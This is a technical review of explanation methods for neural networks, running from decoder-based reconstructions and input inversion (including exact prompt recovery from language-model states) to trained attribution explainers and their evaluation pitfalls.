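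In a separate experiment, Schneider and Vlachos compared ClaDec with Grad-CAM, which scores regions of a layer and enlarges the resulting heat map to the size of the image. They covered one of 16 overlapping squares in each image with grey. A square's Grad-CAM score was the sum of the heat map inside it, and its ClaDec score was the change in the decoded picture inside it. They measured the classifier's accuracy with the highest-scoring square covered and with the lowest-scoring one covered. A larger gap between the two accuracies means the scores better identify what the classifier depends on.

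For VGG-11 on clothing, the gap at the last layer was 12.4 percentage points with ClaDec and zero with Grad-CAM. The zero is expected, because that layer has no spatial layout and Grad-CAM therefore gives every pixel the same score. At the fifth layer from the end, the gap was 6.4 points with ClaDec and 3.6 with Grad-CAM. For the ResNet on colour photographs, Grad-CAM did better at all three layers tested. At the third layer from the end, its gap was 10.5 points and ClaDec's was 0.4.

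In early layers, ClaDec can give a region a high score even if the classifier ignores it. For example, covering a white background with grey changes the decoded picture a lot. Measuring how much covering a square changes the classifier's output would be more direct and require no decoder. The experiment supports ClaDec over Grad-CAM for layers with little spatial layout, but not over heat maps in general, because it leaves out methods such as Integrated Gradients, which score the input pixels directly and so don't need to enlarge a heat map.

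### Information present and information used

The main objection to explaining a model by reconstructing its input is that a decoder shows what one can recover from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the model reads only $x_2$. The decoder recovers $x_2$ exactly. Its best estimate of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, with an error variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so it recovers 81% of the variance of a feature that the model never reads. Integrated Gradients gives that feature a score of zero for every input and baseline.

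The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which depends equally on both features. Because the features are usually close in value, it is hard to estimate either one from their difference, and the best decoder recovers only 5% of each. A reference autoencoder with one latent would instead encode the sum of the features and recover 95% of each.

| Encoder | Share of $x_1$ recovered | Share of $x_2$ recovered |
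|---|---|---|
| Model that reads only $x_2$ | 81% | 100% |
| Model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ | 5% | 5% |
| Reference autoencoder | 95% | 95% |

Comparing the decoder with the reference helps somewhat in the first row, where the decoder recovers $x_1$ worse than the reference does and $x_2$ better. The comparison helps less as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.99, the decoder recovers 98% of $x_1$ and the reference recovers 99.5%. Few people would notice that difference in a picture, even though the model still ignores $x_1$.

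The comparison in the second row is misleading. According to Schneider and Vlachos, details that appear in the reference but not in ClaDec's picture are irrelevant for telling the classes apart. By that rule, the details of neither feature would matter to the model, even though it uses nothing else. The reference can show the limits imposed by the decoder's architecture, the size of the code and the training data, but it cannot separate what a layer computed from what the decoder inferred through correlations.

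Schneider and Vlachos decoded a layer of a classifier before any training, when its weights were random and its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The reconstruction loss was 5.45, lower than the 6.08 after 64 rounds of training. A new classifier trained on the reconstructions from the untrained network reached 85% accuracy. The random layers had preserved enough information to recognise most of the images, but the network had not learned to use it. Their explanation is that random mixtures of pixels roughly preserve the distances between images, while training concentrates on the information needed for the task.

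A layer of a trained model can also carry information that later layers hardly use. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) changed the background texture of photographs and followed the effect through image classifiers. Traces of the change remained recognisable in separate groups of hidden units, but their contributions to the output had different signs and partly cancelled. A decoder applied to such a layer could reconstruct the background clearly even when the background had little net effect on the prediction.

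The same units can also affect different outputs differently. In a vision transformer, Shu weakened the response of a group of 384 units by 10% on 264 new images. This increased the background's average effect on one comparison between classes and decreased it on another. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0002 in the model's raw scores, and the work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. But the finding illustrates why a picture decoded from a layer cannot replace an attribution, since the picture is the same whichever output the user wants to explain. Shu uses reconstructions only to suggest hypotheses, then tests those hypotheses by intervening in the network.

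### Inversion by search and by training

Recovering an input from a model's internal activity is called inversion, and it doesn't require a trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted an image's pixels step by step until a convolutional network's activity matched a target. Dosovitskiy and Brox later trained a network to produce the image in a single pass. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained network was much faster and gave better reconstructions.

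A gradient search fills in missing information according to its starting point, while a trained decoder relies on its training data. For the encoder $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ and a target of 3, a search that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.2, 0.6), but a search that starts elsewhere can end at a different answer.

A search also checks its answer against the model at every step, unlike a trained decoder. Suppose the encoder is $z = x^2$ and the data contain 1 and −1 equally often. Both inputs have a code of 1, so a decoder trained to minimise squared error returns their average, 0, which has a code of 0. A search would end at 1 or −1, either of which has the right code. This averaging is one source of blur in decoded pictures.

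Recovering an input by search does not prove that the model uses the recovered information either. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the features of VGG19, an image classifier, until their correlation with the original features fell to 0.3. In lower and middle layers, a search from these noisy features still recovered images that correlated at 0.9 or higher with the originals. Very different features can therefore yield nearly the same image, and one cannot tell from that image whether the later layers still respond in the same way. Onoo and colleagues define what a feature represents by what can be recovered from it, and they deliberately separate this from what caused the feature.

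Trained decoders are better suited to comparing models. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on 115,000 photographs for SigLIP, the encoder that *Hide and Seek* uses to find concepts, and for its successor, SigLIP2. Both encoders learn to match images with text, but SigLIP2 also learns tasks such as writing captions and predicting hidden parts of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly better at all four image sizes tested. The researchers attribute this to the additional training tasks, although the two encoders were also trained on different selections of the same data. The comparison measures how much information is available in each encoder's features, but not how those features affect a later decision.

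### Diffusion models as decoders

Recent work uses diffusion models, which have already learned what photographs look like, in place of the decoders that produce blurry images. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adds a trainable part to an existing diffusion model so that a classifier's last feature map guides the image it generates. Each classifier needs its own version, which takes 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs.

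Neukirch and colleagues rebuilt 10,000 photographs and ran the classifiers on the results. The rebuilt pictures looked realistic, but the classifier's first choice matched its choice for the original in 63% of cases for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2. In the other cases, the picture led the classifier to a different answer from the one it was meant to help explain. When the researchers first averaged the feature map over all positions, which removes the layout of the image, the match fell to about 20%.

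ResNet50's predictions matched its original ones on 77% of the pictures made from SwinV2's features, a higher rate than on pictures made from its own features. A high match rate may therefore mean only that the pictures are good copies of the photographs, not that they capture something specific to one classifier.

Realistic detail also makes these pictures harder to interpret than blurred ones. If a layer has kept only "small blue bird", the diffusion model can add convincing feathers and a branch. Because the process starts from random noise, a user can check for this by generating several pictures from the same features. Any detail that changes from one picture to the next did not come from the features. The check is incomplete, because the diffusion model may tend to add the same detail every time.

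Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, combine a diffusion model with a search, so they don't need to train anything. At each step they estimate what the finished picture will look like, run the model under study on it, and measure the squared distance between its features and the target. The gradient of this distance then steers the next step. They report that an earlier trained decoder produced plausible images whose features were far from the target, as in the $x^2$ example. Their method aims to avoid this failure by checking the features throughout. It runs on a single graphics processor, but the search needs up to 1,000 repetitions for each of the first five steps. It can also miss important content. One generated picture left out a rocking chair, one of the main objects in the original.

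Like the diffusion model in *Explaining in Diffusion*, this one is still a trained decoder, and its knowledge of photographs shapes the result.

In *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026), an image generator that learned to predict the features of DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, can also decode them into images. Given an image's real features, two versions of the generator rebuilt the image with signal-to-noise ratios of 16.9 and 14.3 decibels, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 14% and 19% of the full brightness range. The reconstructions keep much of the local structure but are far from exact.

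### Recovering a prompt exactly

For language models, the input can be recovered exactly without a trained decoder. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost always produce different internal states in standard decoder-only models, a property called injectivity.

The proof treats the distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. Constructing weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first possibility. The proof then shows that gradient descent cannot move randomly chosen weights into that set in any finite number of steps. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts produce the same state, for example by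 giving two words identical vectors.

They also tested existing models and found no two prompts with the same final state in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In practice, however, rounding can give different prompts the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions when activations are stored with 8 bits but a modest number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

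Nikolaou and colleagues use the result in SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when trying candidates in random order.

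SIPIT needs the states at every position of a layer. In theory, the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing this to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

Reconstruction is a weaker explanation when the decoder can recover the whole input. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + 0.001x_2$, where both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. An output of 3.007 can only come from inputs of 3 and 7, so a perfect decoder recovers both. But the second input contributes almost nothing to the output, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the two inputs scores of 3 and 0.007.

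If a perfect decoder can return the whole prompt from any layer, its output for a given prompt is the same for every layer and every model, so it explains none of them. The proof also covers untrained models with random weights. An imperfect decoder can still show how easily a particular kind of network extracts a detail, but the result depends on the decoder as well as the model. Nikolaou and colleagues make the related point that when an inversion method fails on a language model, missing information is not the reason.

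ClaDec's interpretation of blur assumes instead that a detail missing from the picture is missing from the layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not settle this for image classifiers, because they leave vision transformers as an open problem. But Schneider and Vlachos note that even a single number could in theory encode an entire image without loss, and that a poor reconstruction would then mean the encoder and decoder had failed to use that capacity.

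## Networks trained to output the attribution

ClaDec's decoder returns a picture, and the reader still has to work out which parts of it mattered to the classifier. An amortised explainer is a network that returns the attribution scores directly. Researchers train such networks mainly for speed, because a method like SHAP may run the explained model hundreds of times for one input, while a trained network needs a single pass. Attribution methods also often give different scores for the same prediction, and some researchers hope to resolve these disagreements by training a network to give one answer.

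### Scores to copy or an objective to optimise

The simplest approach is to run a slow attribution method on many inputs and train a network to reproduce its scores. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller did this for language models in 2021 and called the networks Empirical Explainers. This approach still requires running the slow method to produce the training data, and the network copies that method's biases.

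The alternative is to compute the training objective from the explained model's own outputs. FastSHAP, published in 2022, hides random subsets of the features and trains the explainer so that the scores of the visible features add up to the model's output. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ visible and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, give the objective as

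$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big]$$

For $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), the Shapley values of 2 and 1 add up to the right output for every subset, so training can find them without calculating any Shapley values. When features interact, no list of scores fits every subset, so FastSHAP weights the subsets to make the Shapley values the best overall fit.

Pan, Moniz and Chawla argue in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that FastSHAP treats SHAP's scores as correct labels and so can't be better than SHAP. FastSHAP's objective, given above, doesn't use those scores as labels, so the objection applies more directly to Empirical Explainers. But FastSHAP does depend on SHAP's assumptions, including the choice of what replaces a hidden feature.

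### Learn to Rank

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer directly on two common measures of attribution quality. Deletion removes an image's pixels one at a time, highest score first, and averages the classifier's probability for the chosen class over all the steps. A low average means the map found pixels the classifier needs. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a high average is better.

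The same measures work on $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If $x_1$ ranks first, deletion leaves outputs of 1 and then 0, an average of 0.5, and insertion gives 2 and then 3, an average of 2.5. If $x_2$ ranks first, the averages are 1 and 2, which are both worse. For an attribution map $A$, Schinagl and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{del}(A) - \mathrm{ins}(A)$$

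plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. In the example, the loss is −2 for the right order and −1 for the wrong one.

Sorting hinders training because a small change in a score has no effect unless it changes the ranking, so the gradient is almost always zero. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorting with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Sinkhorn, which gives each feature a share of every rank. With the paper's temperature setting of 1, and without the random noise added in training, if two features' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring feature gets 73% of the first rank and the other gets 27%. The first deletion step then removes 73% of the higher-scoring feature and 27% of the other. If the gap grows to 4, the shares become 88% and 12%. The loss therefore changes smoothly with the scores.

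This objective trains the explainer to order regions by importance, so the finished map shows which region matters more but not how much more. The loss in the example is $-1 - q$, where $q$ is the share of the first rank that goes to $x_1$. It keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The loss does not favour the 2 to 1 ratio that both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give.

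The explainer encodes the image with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision encoder whose weights stay fixed. A trained decoder combines features from four of DINOv3's layers with a learned code for the class and outputs one score per pixel. The explained model is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The decoder learns from this model's probabilities for partly covered images and from its gradients.

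Ranking every pixel would be very slow, and the explainer might learn to pick out single pixels to which the classifier is oddly sensitive. Schinagl and colleagues therefore rank the cells of a grid, whose size varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28, and test only 16 steps per image. One pass through the ImageNet training images took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs.

The table gives results for the predicted class on 50,000 validation images. LeGrad uses gradients with respect to the classifier's attention scores. TIS removes sets of image patches and measures the effect. MDA searches for the best order of patches in each image separately, using the same two measures as Learn to Rank.

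| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.006 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| Trained explainer, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
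| Trained explainer, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |

In a single pass, the explainer is slightly worse overall than TIS but about 70 times faster. The last row adds test-time refinement, which adjusts the decoder's weights for each image by taking a few gradient steps on the training loss. Each step runs the explained model again, so refinement is slower than a single pass, but with three steps the explainer outperforms TIS in less than half the time.

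Since these measures are also the training objective, a good result mostly shows that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues therefore tried other measures on 5,000 images. On ROAD, which fills removed regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings, the single-pass explainer scored 0.555, just ahead of TIS at 0.543. On MAS, which takes the size of the attribution scores into account, it scored 0.471, far ahead of TIS but behind MDA at 0.497. The maps are therefore more than an artefact of the training objective.

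### A classifier that changes after training

Schinagl and colleagues also tested an explainer on a classifier that had changed. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier, which then recognised every picture of sunglasses with the circle. The explainer, trained for the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. With up to five refinement steps on the new classifier, the attribution map gradually shifted to the circle.

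The first map could hardly have shown the circle's new role, because a single pass through the explainer does not use the classifier's weights. The explainer always produces the same map for the same image and class, even if the classifier has changed since the explainer was trained. Integrated Gradients and TIS would at least have computed their scores on the new classifier.

An explainer trained for one classifier can do well on a related one. Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer for ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches, and applied it unchanged to ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, the difference between insertion and deletion fell only from 0.715 to 0.650. They conclude that users may often avoid full retraining. The small drop also suggests that the benchmark score comes mostly from finding the object in the photograph, which both classifiers must do, and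 much less from anything specific to one classifier. If so, a high score is weak evidence that an attribution map would reveal a classifier's use of an unusual shortcut.

### SALVAGE

Naouar and colleagues start from FastSHAP but argue that its squared error suits probabilities badly. Their explainer, SALVAGE, gives each image patch two numbers, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. For every set $S$ of visible patches, these add up to a predicted probability,

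$$u(S) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i^+ + \sum_{i \notin S}\phi_i^-\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax function, or its two-class version, the sigmoid. Training minimises the difference between $u(S)$ and the classifier's actual prediction for the masked image. The attribution score of a patch is $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$.

If a classifier's probability is the sigmoid of $2x_1 + x_2$, then at (1, 1) visible values of 2 and 1 and hidden values of 0 reproduce its prediction for every subset. The scores are again 2 and 1, but they are contributions to the log-odds, not the probability. As with FastSHAP, a sum of separate scores can't represent interactions between patches exactly, which Naouar and colleagues list as a limitation.

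SALVAGE also changes how the masks are chosen. Random masks tend to leave the object recognisable in nearly all cases or in hardly any, which gives the explainer few examples of the other outcome. SALVAGE instead builds half of the masks around the patches it currently scores as important and the other half around the rest.

On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, SALVAGE scored 51.3 percentage points on a measure close to insertion minus deletion. ViT-Shapley, a version of FastSHAP for vision transformers, scored 40.3. Attention rollout, the best method without a trained explainer, scored 32.0. The lead was smaller on photographs of pets, where SALVAGE scored 68.5 and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks and needs no training, scored 63.7.

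The benchmark hides patches, as the training does, so it favours the trained explainers. A test without this advantage compared the maps of the pet photographs with outlines that people drew around the relevant regions. SALVAGE placed 64.9% of its attribution inside the outlines, only one percentage point more than a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the classifier and requires no additional training. But the outlines show where people would look, and a classifier may rely on something else.

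A user can check SALVAGE's fidelity directly by comparing the classifier's prediction with $u$ when every patch is visible, since $u$ is then the explainer's own prediction. On MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, exactly one of the two models was right in 9.5% of cases, so the scores for those X-rays added up to a diagnosis that the classifier had not made. On ImageNette, exactly one model was right in 0.9% of cases.

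Naouar and colleagues suggest using the explainer as the classifier, which removes the inconsistency by construction. Accuracy on MURA would fall from 74.1% to 72.5%. Their approach is an option for someone who can replace the model, but it does not explain decisions the original classifier has already made.

### Learning by trial and error

Pan and colleagues train their explainer, FEX, by reinforcement learning. For each feature, the explainer outputs a probability of keeping it. The training procedure draws masks with these probabilities, runs the explained model on the masked inputs, and rewards each mask $m$ with

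$$c(m, x) = \frac{f(m \odot x)}{K_m}$$

where $m \odot x$ is the input with the masked features removed and $K_m$ is the number of features kept. A mask earns a high reward if the model still gives a high output from few features. Policy-gradient training then makes the masks with high rewards more likely. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works without access to the model's weights or gradients.

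Pan and colleagues set out to approximate an attribution that scores each feature by summing the rewards of all the masks that keep it. This sum gives credit to features that have no effect on the output. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). Keeping $x_1$ alone earns a reward of 1, keeping $x_2$ alone earns 0, and keeping both earns one half. The sums are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, whereas Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $x_2$ a score of zero.

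The training objective maximises the expected reward instead of matching these sums, so it leads to different scores. In this example the explainer does best by always keeping $x_1$ and never keeping $x_2$, which happens to be the right answer. For $(2x_1 + x_2)/3$, the three rewards are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. The best policy again keeps only $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero although it supplies a third of the output. These calculations follow from the formulas and leave out two other loss terms, one that encourages variety among the masks and one that aligns the average scores with the class probabilities. Either term could make the scores less extreme.

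FEX reduces the time per explanation by over 97% and memory use by 70% compared with traditional methods that work on any model. Pan and colleagues let those methods query the explained model 100 times per input. They trained one version of FEX on 1.3 million ImageNet images and another on 50,000, but trained FastSHAP only on 50,000 because the full set would have taken too long. The version of FEX trained on 50,000 images is therefore the fairer comparison with FastSHAP.

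### When the training pays for itself

A saving of 97% per explanation says nothing about the cost of training. The break-even count is the number of explanations after which the total time is the same with and without a trained explainer:

$$N = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time per slow explanation} - \text{time per fast explanation}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes 20 hours and cuts the time per explanation from 10 seconds to 0.05. The time saved would equal the training time after about 7,200 explanations (72,000 seconds divided by the 9.95 seconds saved on each).

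Schinagl and colleagues publish break-even counts for their explainer against MDA, TIS and ViT-CX, another method that measures the effect of image patches. Their counts compare elapsed time, although the training used four GPUs and each method ran on one. For someone who pays by the GPU-hour, the counts are four times as high. In the table, the counts in GPU time and those for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LeGrad are calculated from the published timings. They are approximate because the training and the explanations ran on different types of GPU.

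| Alternative | Break-even, elapsed time | Break-even, GPU time | Break-even with three refinement steps, elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 1,190 | 4,750 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 14,100 | 56,300 | 26,100 |
| ViT-CX | 19,200 | 76,800 | 51,800 |
| Integrated Gradients | 69,000 | 276,000 | never |
| Grad-CAM, LeGrad | never | never | never |

The trained explainer is faster than MDA and soon saves more time than its training took. Compared with TIS, it would have to explain more images than the ImageNet validation set contains before it saved GPU time overall. Grad-CAM and LeGrad are faster than the trained explainer, so only better explanations could justify training it instead of using them. In the earlier table, it took 0.01 seconds longer than LeGrad, but its difference between insertion and deletion was 0.473, compared with 0.400 for LeGrad.

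Reducing the number of deletion and insertion steps in training from 16 to 8 cuts training time to about 2 hours, with a small loss of quality. The break-even count against TIS, measured in elapsed time, then falls to 6,250. None of these counts include the time people spend choosing settings.

An explainer also needs training inputs that resemble those the model will receive. Schinagl and colleagues point out that such data may be unavailable for a proprietary model. Their method needs the explained model's gradients, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. SALVAGE and FEX can learn from the model's outputs alone, but they need a very large number of them. Naouar and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifier on masked images for 50 epochs before explaining it, and most existing classifiers haven't been trained this way.

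The count starts again whenever the model changes enough to require a new explainer. A company that updates its classifier every month would save time over TIS only if it explained at least 14,100 images a month. A service that explains every prediction to its users could easily reach that number, but a developer examining a few hundred mistakes would not.

### One answer from six methods

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) want to give doctors a single, stable explanation. They turned patient records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative into text and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, to tell impaired patients from healthy controls, which it did with 72% accuracy. They call the impaired class "Alzheimer's", but its patients had been diagnosed with mild cognitive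 impairment.

The method first applies six attribution methods to the model's last layer. These include Integrated Gradients, conductance and feature ablation, which replaces one value at a time and records the change in the output. Mamalakis and colleagues score each method for stability and sparseness and combine the six lists of scores into a weighted average,

$$\bar\phi = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,\phi^{(k)}$$

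They then train an encoder-decoder network, which they call an explanation optimiser, to output scores $\hat\phi$ that are close to this average and do well on stability and sparseness. The network has two versions, a transformer and a diffusion model. The loss comes from an earlier form of the method, described in *Solving the Enigma* (Mamalakis et al., 2024).

Sparseness here is the Gini index, familiar as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all features have equal scores and close to 1 if a single feature has the whole score. Relative input stability compares the explanation of an input $x$ with that of slightly altered inputs $x'$ that the model puts in the same class:

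$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \,/\, \lVert\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert \,/\, \lVert x\rVert}$$

Despite its name, RIS measures instability, so lower values are better. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the relative change in the model's output instead of its input.

The table gives average results for impaired patients, then for controls. Some versions use the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the layer's activations. The version in the last row adds a constraint that straightens a UMAP projection of the scores.

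| Method | RIS (lower is more stable) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 / 5.62 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| Gradient times activation, sparse autoencoder | 5.63 / 5.62 | 0.20 / 0.17 |
| Diffusion optimiser | 9.28 / 9.31 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Diffusion optimiser, sparse autoencoder | 9.28 / 9.18 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Transformer optimiser | 5.05 / 5.07 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Transformer optimiser, sparse autoencoder | 1.62 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
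| Transformer optimiser, sparse autoencoder, UMAP constraint | 5.44 / 5.47 | 0.40 / 0.41 |

A trained network does not guarantee stability, since the diffusion optimiser is less stable than multiplying gradients by activations. The sparse autoencoder makes almost no difference in the first four rows. It improves stability greatly only when combined with the transformer, and sparseness then falls as well. The UMAP constraint restores the sparseness, with what Mamalakis and colleagues describe as a modest loss of stability. By their figures, however, RIS ends up higher than for the plain transformer, so the whole gain on that measure is lost.

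The size of the drop is hard to judge because the published values are probably logarithms. In the formulas, dividing ROS by RIS cancels the term that depends on the explanation, at least when the same altered input is the worst case for both, so the ratio should be similar for every method on the same data. The ratio of the published values ranges from about 2 to 12, but the difference between them is close to 11.3 in each of the first six rows, as expected if they are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the drop from 5.07 to 1.00 means that instability fell by a factor of nearly 60.

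### A loss that contradicts its purpose

Mamalakis and colleagues print the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\mathrm{RIS}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\mathrm{ROS}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{Sparseness} + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{distance}(\hat\phi, \bar\phi)$$

Training minimizes this loss. The instability measures are in the denominators, so higher instability lowers the loss. Lower sparseness also lowers it. Yet the paper's text describes the best explanation as having high sparseness and low instability.

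The published results for controls show the conflict. With the paper's preferred weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three terms add up to 0.08 for the plain transformer and 0.15 for the much more stable version with a sparse autoencoder, so the formula favors the less stable explanation. The formula may be misprinted, or the code may define the measures the other way round. The results can't settle this, because the stability may come from the fourth term, which has the largest weight, 0.5.

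Correcting the signs would make the loss match the text, but the network would still be trained on the measures later used to evaluate it. Learn to Rank has the same weakness, although deletion and insertion at least depend on how the classifier responds to changes in its input. A network could do well on stability and sparseness even if its output didn't depend on the explained model at all. For example, if it gave the first word of every record a score of 1 and every other word 0, its RIS would be exactly zero and its sparseness almost perfect.

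Only the distance to the average of the six methods prevents this, and that average doesn't measure fidelity either. One of the six methods uses the activations as scores, regardless of how the later computation uses them. If the output depends only on $x_1$ and both activations are 1, this method gives the unused $x_2$ a score of 1. An equally weighted average then gives $x_2$ a score of one sixth, even if the other five methods give it zero. When methods disagree because they measure different quantities, as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the average measures neither quantity.

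The transformer's explanations may vary little from patient to patient. Within the impaired class, the standard deviation of their sparseness was 0.0003, compared with 0.038 for gradient times activation. This could mean that every patient received nearly identical scores, or that the scores were arranged differently but had the same overall inequality. The first possibility is plausible because the decoder may receive the target average as an input during training but receives zeros instead in use, so it could learn to rely on information that is later missing.

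It is also unclear whether the network saves any time. The main text describes it as generating an explanation from the original input, but in the appendix the transformer's input is attribution vectors, with seven numbers for each of 512 positions. If the network needs the scores of all six methods to produce its own, each explanation takes longer than with any one of those methods alone.

Mamalakis and colleagues tested the optimisers on BrainLat, a Latin American patient dataset, without further training. The transformer with a sparse autoencoder was even more stable there, with an RIS of 0.68 for impaired patients and 0.47 for controls. ModernBERT's accuracy on these patients was only about 55%, so stable scores don't show that the model has found useful signs of disease. The version with the UMAP constraint has the same averages for impaired patients in both datasets, to four decimal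 places on all three measures, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

For a clinical assessment, Mamalakis and colleagues gave the highest-scoring half of the tokens to ChatGPT. It found coherent signs of cognitive decline in the explanations that used a sparse autoencoder, but found artefacts in the plain transformer's explanations, such as counts that belonged to the test instructions. They take this as evidence for the sparse autoencoder. But a classifier with 72% accuracy may well rely on artefacts, and if it does, the explanation that reveals them is the more faithful one. Removing the highlighted tokens and running ModernBERT again would help to show whether the classifier relies on them.

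The ranking of sources also differs between versions of the optimiser. For patients with milder impairment in a three-class task, one version gave the most weight to copying a clock, the second part of a word-learning test and a questionnaire on daily activities. With the UMAP constraint, the top three were the same part of the word-learning test, a reading test and a test of naming animals. The two lists have only one test in common, although Mamalakis and colleagues hope to use such lists to decide which tests patients can skip.

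## Whether the explanation describes the model or the decoder

Mamalakis and colleagues used two optimisers that ranked the patients' tests differently for the same task, so at least part of each ranking came from the optimiser. A common fidelity check tests whether the highlighted features are enough to predict the class, but an auxiliary network can pass it with features unrelated to the class.

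### How the choice of features can reveal the class

Some amortised explainers select features instead of scoring them. A selector network keeps a few features of each input and hides the rest, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the input from what remains. In two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, the two networks train together, and training favours selections that lead the predictor to the right class.

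Suppose every image belongs to class A or class B, and the selector may keep only one pixel. It keeps the top-left pixel of every A and the bottom-right pixel of every B. Both pixels are black in every image, so their values don't distinguish the classes. But the predictor can detect which pixel is visible, and it learns that top-left means A. It reaches 100% accuracy, and a user who reads the explanation concludes that the classes differ in their corners. The selector has already classified each image, using pixels that the explanation hides.

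*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this behaviour on the MNIST digits, where L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel per image. The paper also proves that the best solution to the training objective keeps at most one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every additional feature.

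A selector can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call a control-flow feature. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to keep. It can then leave troponin out, because the predictor can infer the level from the type of image, so the doctor doesn't learn that troponin mattered.

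### Scoring with a separately trained evaluator

The predictor learns this code because it trains on the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random choices. It learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

where $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, $m(x, r)$ is the input with the other features hidden, and $q$ is the evaluator's probability for the correct class $y$. In the corner example, the evaluator has seen the top-left pixel kept as often for B as for A, so it can only guess.

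They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections in the same way. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. The table gives the accuracies on MNIST, where random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
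| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

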